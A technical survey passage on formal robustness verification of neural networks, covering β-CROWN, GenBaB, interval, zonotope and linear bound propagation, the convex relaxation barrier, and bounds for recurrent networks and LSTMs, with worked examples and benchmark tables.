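Early verifiers of this kind solved a linear program for every case, which is accurate but slow. Linear bound propagation is much faster and runs on graphics processors, but its basic form cannot use the inequalities that splits introduce. For example, in the case where h₁ is off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 must hold. Basic bound propagation removes the ReLU but ignores this inequality, which does no harm in the tree above but generally loosens the bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the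 inequality with little extra computation.

Suppose that in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 the verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂. The square alone gives 3. But for any number β ≥ 0,

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂)

because the term being subtracted is never positive in this case. The right-hand side is linear, and its maximum on the square is |2 − β| + |1 − β|. That is 3 for β = 0, 2 for β = 0.5 and 1 for β = 1. The true maximum is 1, at (1, −1), so a good choice of β recovers it exactly. β-CROWN attaches one such multiplier to every split neuron and improves them all by gradient steps. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the optimisation at any point and remain sound.

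The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. If h₁ and h₂ are both on, then x₁ ≥ 0. Suppose the network has a third neuron, ReLU(x₁ + 0.5), and the verifier assumes that it is off, which requires x₁ ≤ −0.5. No input satisfies all three assumptions. A verifier that uses plain bound propagation may miss this contradiction and can split every neuron without reaching a verdict, so Wang and colleagues say that combining plain bound propagation with branching does not give an exact verifier. With the multipliers, the bound on an empty case can improve without limit, and the verifier discards the case. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branching on ReLUs is sound and complete.

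Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 100 problems per network and a one-hour limit per problem. On the first network, an older verifier that solved linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36 per cent of the problems. β-CROWN took 118 seconds on average and timed out on 3 per cent, while examining 208,000 cases per problem against the older verifier's 1,000 or so. Some of that speed comes from running on a graphics processor, so the comparison is between whole systems and not just between two kinds of bound.

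An exact verifier with a time limit is in practice incomplete, and its success varies with the network. β-CROWN certified 72.7 per cent of the images on a small convolutional MNIST network, where an attack had shown that no verifier could certify more than 73.2 per cent. On a fully connected network with five layers of 100 neurons, it certified 69.9 per cent against an upper bound of 84.2 per cent. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran several exact methods on 79 image classifiers and found that the best ones solved different problems, so it helps to run more than one.

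### ReLU recurrent networks

Verifying a ReLU recurrent network on a sequence of fixed length needs no new theory, because the network can be unrolled and the four inequalities then encode each ReLU in each copy of the cell. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) proved that recurrent and feedforward networks are equivalent on runs of bounded length, and used this result to build a sound and complete verification procedure.

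In their setting, which is broader than classifying a given sequence, a recurrent network controls an agent, the agent's action changes its environment, and the environment's new state supplies the next input. The properties describe behaviour over time, such as "the agent stays within a safe region for the next ten steps". Hosseini and Lomuscio, in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, later gave a more efficient mixed-integer encoding for the same kind of system, in which the environment may respond to an action in more than one way. Their method is complete for properties over a bounded number of steps, but sound and incomplete for runs of unlimited length.

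Sequence length is the main obstacle to exact verification. A cell with k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns per step, so T steps allow up to 2ᵏᵀ. A cell with two ReLUs has up to 4 patterns after one step, 16 after two and about a million after ten. A cell with 32 ReLUs that reads seven frames has 224 ReLUs once unrolled, and up to about 10⁶⁷ patterns.

These are worst cases, because stable ReLUs need no case split. The total of 224 ReLUs is also smaller than in the collision-avoidance networks. But the share of unstable neurons tends to grow along the sequence, because the range of possible states widens and a wider range is more likely to include zero. For example, if a neuron stays on, multiplies its previous state by 1.5 and adds a new input that may vary by 0.1 in either direction, the range of its state has width 0.2 after one step and about 2.6 after five.

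The difficulty of exact verification also depends heavily on which frames may change. If only the last frame is perturbed, every earlier state is known, so at most k neurons can be unstable, however long the sequence is. Perturbing the first frame can make all kT neurons unstable. An exact verifier may therefore solve a long sequence with a late perturbation but fail on a much shorter one with an early perturbation.

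A second exact method uses reachable sets. The verifier computes the set of all states that the cell can reach after each step, instead of passing the unrolled network to a solver. Tran and colleagues did this for recurrent networks in 2023 with star sets. A star set contains every point that equals a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights satisfy a given list of linear inequalities.

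The two-neuron example can be read as a single step of such a cell. The input square is a star set with centre (0, 0), vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and weights x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The linear part of the layer changes the vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and leaves the inequalities unchanged. The first ReLU splits the set in two. One piece gains the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged, while the other gains x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and has its first coordinate set to zero. The second ReLU splits both pieces again. The four resulting pieces are the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), two of its edges, and one of its corners. The largest value of h₁ + h₂ on this triangle is 2, which matches the table of cases.

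At the next step, each piece passes through the cell's weights, gains new weighted vectors for the next frame, and may split again, so four pieces can become sixteen. The method avoids a large mixed-integer program, but the cases multiply just as they do with unrolling. König and colleagues also note that each optimisation over a star set requires solving a linear program.

Neither route covers LSTMs, because no finite number of linear pieces can represent their gates or their products exactly.

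### A transformer that a solver can handle

Attention poses the same two problems, in its softmax and in its products. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) removed the first by replacing the network's softmax with sparsemax, which also turns scores into non-negative weights that sum to one but is piecewise linear.

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, where τ is chosen so that the weights sum to one. For the scores 1, 0.5 and −1, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. To find τ, one sorts the scores and determines how many stay positive after the subtraction. Binary variables can encode both steps, with one set for the sorted order and another for which scores receive nonzero weight. Once these variables are fixed, the weights are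 a linear function of the scores.

The products remain, so the result is a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. Solvers can handle the products by splitting the factors' ranges into smaller pieces and bounding the product on each piece. The answer is then exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Liao and colleagues also simplified layer normalisation so that it subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which keeps it linear.

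The network warns of lane departures on a motorway by predicting whether the car will leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all. Its input is ten time steps with 14 measurements each, such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane. It has one layer with two attention heads, and Liao and colleagues describe their networks as having about 1,600 neurons. Their timing tests allowed only the last time step to change, but even this required about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. The plain encoding took an average of 2,367 seconds over five inputs, and some runs reached the time limit of about an hour.

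Two additions reduced the average to 223 seconds. The first computes a tighter range for each sparsemax weight, using the fact that a weight is smallest when its own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible. The second searches for counterexamples outwards in shells, first within a distance of 0.01, then between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. If the solver runs out of time in a later shell, the shells it has already cleared still give a certified radius.

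Liao and colleagues used the verifier to compare the transformer with a ReLU network of similar size that has no attention. Of 60 inputs, the transformer was more robust on 26, less robust on 32 and equally robust on 2. They then trained five networks of each kind and checked 20 inputs per network at a distance of 0.01. The ReLU networks were robust in all 100 checks and the transformers in 69, although the transformer in the first test was more accurate than the ReLU network. Because the verifier is exact, loose bounds cannot explain this difference, as they might with an incomplete verifier. But the comparison covers only one task and small networks, so it is limited evidence about transformers in general.

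The substitution appears to have little effect on accuracy. With one layer and the simplified normalisation, the sparsemax transformer classified 98.31 per cent of cases correctly and the softmax version 97.95 per cent. Someone who can choose the architecture could therefore choose one that is easier to verify. However, the proof applies only to the sparsemax network, not to a softmax transformer already in use.

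### Branching on any nonlinear operation

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which keeps the ordinary network and generalises the branching instead. GenBaB can split the input range of any nonlinear operation, including the exponentials, products, divisions and square roots inside a transformer.

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on both sides, so one split removes all of its relaxation error. Other operations never become linear, so splitting reduces their error, because relaxations are tighter on shorter ranges, but never eliminates it. For example, the straight line that bounds x² from above on a range of width w exceeds it by at most w²/4. The maximum error is 1 on the range from −1 to 1, 0.25 after a split in the middle, and 0.0625 after each half is split in the middle again.

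GenBaB first tries linear bound propagation without splitting. If that fails, it repeatedly takes an unresolved case, chooses a neuron and where to split its range, computes new bounds for the two halves, and discards any half whose margin is positive. It stops when no cases are left or time runs out.

Choosing the split point is harder than for ReLU, where only zero makes sense. Before verification, GenBaB finds the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines for each of many possible ranges, and stores the results in a table. This is done once per network and takes about 12 minutes for a vision transformer. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. It avoids a full computation for every candidate by reusing linear bounds from the first pass, which relate each neuron directly to the input.

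Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat the patches like words. The images came from CIFAR-10, each pixel value could change by up to 1/255, and each problem had a time limit of 300 seconds. They first removed the images that basic linear bounds could certify and those for which an attack succeeded. The table gives the number of images each method certified. DeepT, a verifier designed for transformers, does not branch.

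| Transformer | Images left | DeepT | Linear bounds, no branching | Branching on ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Branching raises the total here from 22 certified images to 242 out of 300. Almost all of the gain comes from splitting the ReLUs in the ordinary layers that follow attention, which alone certifies 235 images. Splitting everything else as well adds 7. This is probably because splitting a ReLU removes its error completely, whereas splitting a product only reduces it. For these small models and tiny perturbations, loose ReLU bounds seem to have been a bigger obstacle than attention.

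General branching matters more in networks without ReLUs to split. On a four-layer network with sine activations, it raised the number of certified images from 4 to 60 out of 100. It helped less on LSTMs. For an LSTM with 32 hidden neurons that takes an MNIST image as seven frames, the count rose from 82 to 84, out of 98 images for which an attack had found no adversarial example. PROVER, the specialised verifier for recurrent networks, certified 63. For an LSTM with 64 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10, GenBaB raised the count from 9 to 14 out of 100.

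GenBaB is exact on networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, because there it reduces to β-CROWN's splitting, for which the completeness theorem holds. Shi and colleagues state no such theorem for transformers and LSTMs. GenBaB is sound on these networks, but in the experiments above it left 58 of the 300 transformer images without a proof or a counterexample.

Repeatedly splitting every range would eventually prove robustness wherever the smallest margin is positive, as dividing the perturbation set into ever smaller boxes does. But this requires a rule that never permanently neglects a range, and choosing ranges purely by estimated improvement does not guarantee that. Even so, every problem was settled on a benchmark for planning the output of power plants, whose nonlinearities include sines, products and squares. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB proved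 the other 22.

### Which architectures have exact verifiers

| Architecture | Exact verifier | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU | Yes: Reluplex, mixed-integer programming, β-CROWN | Feasible only if few neurons are unstable or the bounds are tight |
| Recurrent networks with ReLU | Yes: unrolling, star sets | Fixed sequence length; the cases can multiply at every step |
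| LSTMs | None with a completeness proof | GenBaB can split the gates and products but may return "unknown" |
| Transformers with sparsemax and simplified normalisation | Yes, up to solver tolerance | Demonstrated on about 1,600 neurons |
| Standard transformers with softmax | None with a completeness proof | GenBaB, as for LSTMs |

Exact verifiers also exist for some graph networks, on a given graph with a limited number of changes.

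The mixed-integer encoding applies to state-space models if the coefficients of the recurrence are fixed and the other layers use ReLU, because the unrolled model is then piecewise linear. It does not apply to models such as Mamba, where the coefficients depend on the input through an exponential. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a single framework for verifying agents based on feedforward networks, recurrent networks and state-space models. It allows several agents to act in the same environment and checks properties of both bounded and unbounded runs.

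Recent progress on exact verification has come mostly from combining existing methods. According to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN uses β-CROWN for splits on ReLUs and GenBaB for splits on other operations. For smaller networks, it can also call a mixed-integer solver after computing tight bounds l and u by linear bound propagation. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. These shrink the relaxation without creating new cases.

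Newer research on transformers has largely moved away from exact verification. In their 2026 paper, Liu, Zhang and Zhao argue that computing exact output bounds often takes exponential time and does not scale to real models. They instead work on tighter incomplete bounds for the products in attention. GenBaB's results are another reason to tighten these bounds, since a branching verifier computes a bound for every case it creates, and tighter bounds would let it finish with fewer cases.

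## Bound propagation in fully connected and convolutional networks

Branching verifiers such as β-CROWN need a new bound for every case, so each bound must be quick to compute. Bound propagation achieves this by passing a simple description of the perturbation set through the network one operation at a time, without calling a solver. The description may be a box, a zonotope or a pair of linear functions. Without branching, each of these gives a sound but incomplete verifier.

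The networks in this section alternate affine layers, z = Wx + b, with ReLUs. Stable ReLUs cause no loss of precision, so the methods differ in how they handle affine layers and unstable ReLUs.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number. At an affine layer it is convenient to store these as a centre μ and a radius r:

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

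where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so the range from l to u becomes the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The same works for tanh and sigmoid. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

In the two-neuron network, the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have centre 0 and radius 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Treating each neuron separately gave the same loose bound earlier. The ranges for h₁ and h₂ are exact, and the error comes only from the final addition.

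Intervals would lose precision here even without the ReLUs. If x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the sum (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ lies between −2 and 2, but adding the ranges of the two terms gives −4 to 4. This happens at any affine layer whose inputs depend on one another, as they nearly always do in a deep network. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks, so they train the network to make its interval bounds tight.

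### Zonotopes

In 2018, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, applied abstract interpretation to fully connected and convolutional networks. This is a technique from program analysis that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. Their sets included zonotopes, in which every number is a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms:

x = a₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₚeₚ, with each eᵢ between −1 and 1

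The verifier now handles affine layers exactly, because it adds up the coefficients of each noise term. With x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, the sum that intervals could not bound tightly is 2e₁.

An unstable ReLU is not a linear function of its input, so some precision has to go. AI2 used a general-purpose approximation that was slow and imprecise. The verifier DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses the ReLU in a strip between two parallel lines:

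h = λz + δ + δ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and δ = −ul/(2(u − l))

The new noise term e_new moves h between the bottom and the top of the strip. Singh and colleagues proved that this slope gives the strip the smallest possible area. In the two-neuron network l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and δ are both ½:

h₁ = ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₃
h₂ = ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₄
y = 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄

The terms in e₂ cancel, and the upper bound drops from 4 to 3. The zonotope still treats e₃ and e₄ as independent, although the same two inputs determine both. The lower bound worsens to −1, even though a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative, because the lower edge of the strip is the line λz, which is negative whenever z is.

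DeepZ reached a verification accuracy of 97 per cent on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds per image on average. It also rounds its coefficients outwards, which makes it sound for floating-point arithmetic, a guarantee that the Reluplex implementation lacked.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Two groups dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel: Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, whose method is CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, whose verifier is DeepPoly. For ReLU networks the two methods are nearly the same. They bound each unstable ReLU by

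αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1

The upper line comes from the mixed-integer relaxation. The lower line is valid for every such α because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The verifier then works backwards from the quantity it wants to bound. For an upper bound, it proceeds as follows.

1. Write the quantity as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
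2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each output that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
3. Replace each z by its formula Wx + b and collect terms.
4. Repeat for the layer before, until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Maximise the resulting linear function a·x + d over the perturbation set.

In the last step, the maximum over a ball of radius ε around x₀ has the closed form a·x₀ + d + ε‖a‖. Here ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball, the Euclidean length of a for ℓ₂, and the largest absolute value of a coefficient for ℓ₁. For y, the procedure gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

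The worked example of Singh and colleagues begins with these same two neurons and adds a second hidden layer, k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and k₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The two class scores are s₁ = k₁ + k₂ + 1 and s₂ = k₂. Since h₁ + h₂ is never negative, k₁ is stable and equals h₁ + h₂. The input of k₂ lies between −2 and 2, so k₂ ≤ ½(h₁ − h₂) + 1. Substituting backwards gives

s₁ ≤ 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2
s₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + 4 = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4

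and so s₁ ≤ 5.5. The true maximum is 5, and intervals give 7.

These bounds put the first class's score between 1 and 5.5 and its rival's between 0 and 2. Because the ranges overlap, comparing them doesn't prove that the first class always scores higher. But the margin s₁ − s₂ equals k₁ + 1, which is at least 1. A verifier should therefore substitute backwards from the margin rather than from each score separately. Gowal and colleagues do the same with intervals by merging the last layer with the comparison, which would be enough to prove the result for this network.

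The two lines for a neuron depend on l and u, which the verifier computes with the same backward procedure. It does this for every layer in turn, so the time grows with the square of the number of layers. Even so, Zhang and colleagues handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also covers sigmoid and tanh, which it bounds with tangents and chords of the curve.

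Here is what each method can prove about the two-neuron network, with α = 0 for the linear bounds.

| Claim | True? | Intervals (0 to 4) | Zonotope (−1 to 3) | Linear bounds (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y > −0.5 | Yes | Proved | Unknown | Proved |
| y < 4.5 | Yes | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| y < 3.5 | Yes | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
| y < 2.5 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| y < 1.5 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

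The claim y < 2.5 is the robustness question that the exact methods settled by splitting. The output of these three methods does not distinguish it from the false claim below it.

### Choosing the lower slope by gradient

CROWN and DeepPoly choose α by a fixed rule, taking 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The earlier Fast-Lin method used parallel lines, and Zhang and colleagues report that the adaptive choice increased certified radii by up to 26 per cent.

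A smaller area does not always give a better bound, however. Suppose that the correct class scores y and its rival scores x₁ − 0.5. The correct class always wins, because y ≥ x₁. To prove this, the verifier needs a lower bound on y − x₁. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two neurons,

y − x₁ ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂

and the smallest value of the right-hand side on the square is −|α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|. Every combination of zeros and ones gives −1, which is too low. Setting both slopes to ½ gives 0, which is exact. (The zonotope, whose lower line has slope ½ here, also succeeds.) But for a lower bound on y alone, slopes of 0 are best and slopes of ½ give −1. The best slope depends on the question, and a rule that looks only at l and u cannot take the question into account.

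α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent on the final bound. In the example, raising both slopes from 0 to ¼ lifts the bound from −1 to −½, and raising them to ½ lifts it to 0. As with the multipliers in β-CROWN, the verifier can stop at any point, since every slope between 0 and 1 is valid. According to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds of intermediate layers together with the final one. This matters because the upper line has no free slope, and the only way to lower it is to tighten l and u.

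No choice of α helps with y < 2.5. The upper bound on y uses only the upper lines, so it stays at 3.

### Convolutions and general computation graphs

A convolution is an affine map, so the formulas above apply to it unchanged. If a filter has weights 1, −2 and 1 and each input can change by up to ε, IBP convolves the centres with these weights and the radii with their absolute values, 1, 2 and 1. Each output can therefore change by up to 4ε.

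Neighbouring windows overlap, and backward substitution takes advantage of this. The sum of two adjacent outputs is

(x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) + (x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄) = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄

which can change by at most 4ε, whereas adding the two intervals gives 8ε. Collecting coefficients in this way is the same computation that training software performs when it passes gradients back through a convolution, so fast code for it already exists. Average pooling is affine too. Max pooling is not, but it has simple linear bounds, since the maximum is at least as large as any one of its inputs and no larger than the highest of their upper bounds.

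The library auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN is built on, extends backward substitution to any network that can be expressed as a graph of operations. Each type of operation needs only one rule, which converts linear coefficients on its output into linear coefficients on its inputs plus a constant. The library applies these rules from the output back to the inputs. Where several later operations use the same value, it adds the coefficients from those operations.

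A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so combining the coefficients from both paths can give a tighter bound than adding their separate ranges. In h₁ − x₁, for example, x₁ reaches the output both through the ReLU and directly. Adding separate ranges gives an upper bound of 2 + 1 = 3, while combining coefficients gives ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 − x₁, which is at most 2. The true maximum is 1. Ladner and colleagues' report lists convolutional, residual and recurrent networks and transformers among those the library supports. The library can therefore produce sound bounds for these networks, but the bounds may be too loose to certify anything.

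### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes and better intermediate bounds improve the results. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how far such refinements can close the gap to the exact answer. If a verifier looks only at a ReLU's own input z, the tightest convex relaxation is a triangle, which combines the usual upper line with both lower bounds, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. All the zonotope and linear methods above use this triangle or something looser. Salman and colleagues also proved that a family of methods based on dual optimisation problems, which had looked like an alternative, cannot do better than the triangles.

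To find the limit in practice, they solved linear programs that used the triangle relaxation for every neuron, first to get the best possible l and u throughout the network and then to bound the margin. This took around 100 million linear programs and more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines. They compared the results with a greedy method that amounts to linear bound propagation, and with the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, limited to an hour per image.

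The table shows bounds on the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies for at least one input in the perturbation set. The networks classify MNIST digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. All errors are percentages.

| Training | ε | At least (counterexamples) | At most (mixed-integer) | At most (all triangles) | At most (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
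| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.18 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| For certification | 0.1 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| For certification | 0.3 | 59.85 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

In the first three rows, the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on some images, so the true error lies between the first two figures. Wherever it lies in that range, more than half of the gap between the greedy bound and the true error remains after all that computation, and in the second row about three quarters or more remains.

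In the last row, by contrast, the triangle relaxation comes within a third of a percentage point of the exact answer, so the barrier hardly matters for that network. However, the network misclassifies 39 per cent of the unaltered images.

Certified radii followed a similar pattern. For ten MNIST images and a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the average certified radius rose from 0.0150 with the greedy method to 0.0189 with all triangles, while an attack needed an average distance of 0.0527 to succeed. A weak attack probably explains little of the gap between 0.0189 and 0.0527, because in the fourth row of the table, where the exact answer is known, the same attack found an error of 13.39 per cent, compared with a true error of 14.45 per cent.

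The two-neuron network has the same problem on a small scale. The linear program with both triangles still gives y ≤ 3, so no method of this kind can prove y < 2.5 without splitting.

### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies to relaxations that use only z, and one way to avoid it is to use the separate inputs that make up z. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂. Zero is also at most 1 + x₂, so h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum and proves y < 2.5 without splitting.

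Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived all inequalities of this kind for a single ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but their algorithm takes only linear time to find the one that a given point violates most. They used it in two verifiers. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's bounds and replaces the upper lines of some neurons with better ones. OptC2V adds the inequalities as cutting planes to the linear program with all triangles.

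They tested both on the first 1,000 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images each method certified. The last row gives the number for which an attack failed, so no sound verifier could certify more.

| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | MNIST, small convolutional | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
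|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 162 | 652 | 359 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 392 | 274 | 691 | 390 |
| All triangles | 201 | 307 | 242 | 743 | 373 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 528 | 436 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 736 | 399 |
| Upper limit | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the linear program with all triangles on four of these five networks, and it was faster on all five. On the network with six layers of 100 neurons, it took 8.7 seconds per image, compared with 50.5 for the linear program. OptC2V certified more than twice as many images as the linear program on that network, but it took 137 seconds per image and left about half of the possible images uncertified.

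kPoly, an earlier verifier by Singh and others, relaxes several neurons of a layer together. In the two-neuron network, as the star sets showed, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. A relaxation of both neurons at once can include this inequality, whereas separate relaxations cannot. The groups have to be small, because the on/off patterns multiply with every neuron added.

Inequalities like h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 can also enter bound propagation directly, with a multiplier, just as split constraints do in β-CROWN. For any β ≥ 0,

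y ≤ y + β(2 − h₁ − h₂)

and β = 1 reduces the right-hand side to 2. The cutting planes in the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN come from two components, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which work alongside optimised slopes and branching. The barrier has not gone away, since it is a theorem about one kind of relaxation. Current verifiers get past it by spending extra time on cuts and splits. Work on cheaper bounds also continues, and in 2026 Liu, Zhang and Zhao carried the optimised slopes over to the products in attention.

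Looseness in l and u also builds up from layer to layer in every method in this section. Salman and colleagues expected this to be a particular problem for very deep networks and recurrent ones.

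## Bounds for recurrent networks on inputs of fixed length

Once the sequence length is fixed, backward substitution works on a recurrent network much as it does on a feedforward one, with one layer per time step. Ko and colleagues built POPQORN on this idea, and later verifiers differ mainly in how they bound the nonlinear operations inside the cell. These methods are incomplete, unlike the exact verifiers for ReLU recurrent networks, but the guarantees from both apply only to the chosen sequence length.

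### Back through two steps

Consider a simple recurrent network with two steps and one score s:

z₁ = Wh₀ + Ux₁ + b, h₁ = φ(z₁)
z₂ = Wh₁ + Ux₂ + b, h₂ = φ(z₂)
s = v·h₂ + c

The verifier bounds every entry of z₁, then every entry of z₂, and uses these ranges to enclose each activation between two lines. It then derives an upper bound on s as follows.

1. Replace each entry of h₂ by its upper or lower line, according to the sign of its weight in v. This gives s ≤ Λ₂z₂ + constant, where Λ₂ is v with each entry multiplied by the slope of the chosen line.
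2. Insert the formula for z₂, which gives s ≤ (Λ₂W)h₁ + Λ₂Ux₂ + constant.
3. Treat Λ₂W as the weights on h₁ and choose lines again, which gives new coefficients Λ₁ on z₁.
4. Insert the formula for z₁. The initial state h₀ is known, so only the two frames remain:

s ≤ Λ₁Ux₁ + Λ₂Ux₂ + constant

If each frame can move within a ball of radius ε, the maximum is the value at the original frames plus ε(‖Λ₁U‖ + ‖Λ₂U‖), with the same norms as for feedforward networks. Each additional frame adds one such term, and holding a frame fixed removes its term.

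The bounding lines depend on ε, so no formula gives the certified radius, and Ko and colleagues find it by binary search. At each ε they check whether the lower bound on the correct class's score is at least the upper bound on every rival score. This test is stricter than bounding the margin by backward substitution.

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections can serve as the first step of a recurrent cell. Call its hidden numbers p and q, and let frame t contain the numbers aₜ and bₜ:

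pₜ = ReLU(pₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁ + aₜ + bₜ)
qₜ = ReLU(pₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁ + aₜ − bₜ)

The state starts at zero, a₁ and b₁ lie between −1 and 1, a₂ and b₂ lie between −1 and 0, and the score is p₂. As before, p₁ + q₁ is never more than 2, but linear bounds give only p₁ + q₁ ≤ a₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The input to p₂ really lies between −2 and 2, and the verifier puts it between −2 and 3. Its upper line is therefore

p₂ ≤ 3(p₁ + q₁ + a₂ + b₂ + 2)/5

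and substituting for p₁ + q₁ gives p₂ ≤ 0.6(a₁ + a₂ + b₂) + 2.4, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2.

The error from step one affects step two in two ways. It widens the range of the input to p₂, which raises the upper line, and it also loosens the bound when the verifier substitutes for p₁ + q₁. With the correct range of −2 to 2, the line would be p₂ ≤ (p₁ + q₁ + a₂ + b₂ + 2)/2 and the final bound would be 2.5, so each effect accounts for half of the excess. The errors in p₂ and q₂ would affect a third step in the same two ways.

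### What an LSTM adds

An LSTM computes its gates with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and multiplies them by other uncertain quantities. Two of these products have the form σ(x)·tanh(y), and the third, in which the forget gate scales the old memory, has the form σ(x)·y. Each product is a curved surface above the rectangle of possible values of x and y. Lines are no longer enough to enclose it, so the verifier needs a plane below it and a plane above it:

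Ax + By + C ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ A′x + B′y + C′

Tilting the planes can make a large difference. Suppose a forget gate f lies between 0 and 1 and the old memory c between −1 and 1. Horizontal planes give −1 ≤ fc ≤ 1. But (f − ½)c always lies between −½ and ½, so

c/2 − ½ ≤ fc ≤ c/2 + ½

This halves the gap and also preserves the link between the new memory and the old one, which later substitutions can use.

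The best planes for the actual surfaces have no simple formula, so POPQORN computes each plane by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. It must do this for every product in every hidden unit at every time step, which makes it slow.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with formulas. Its verifier uses zonotopes, so the two planes must be parallel. The formulas cover nine cases, according to whether each of the ranges of x and y is positive, is negative or includes zero. If both ranges are positive, for instance, the lower plane passes through two opposite corners of the surface and the upper plane is tangent to the surface.

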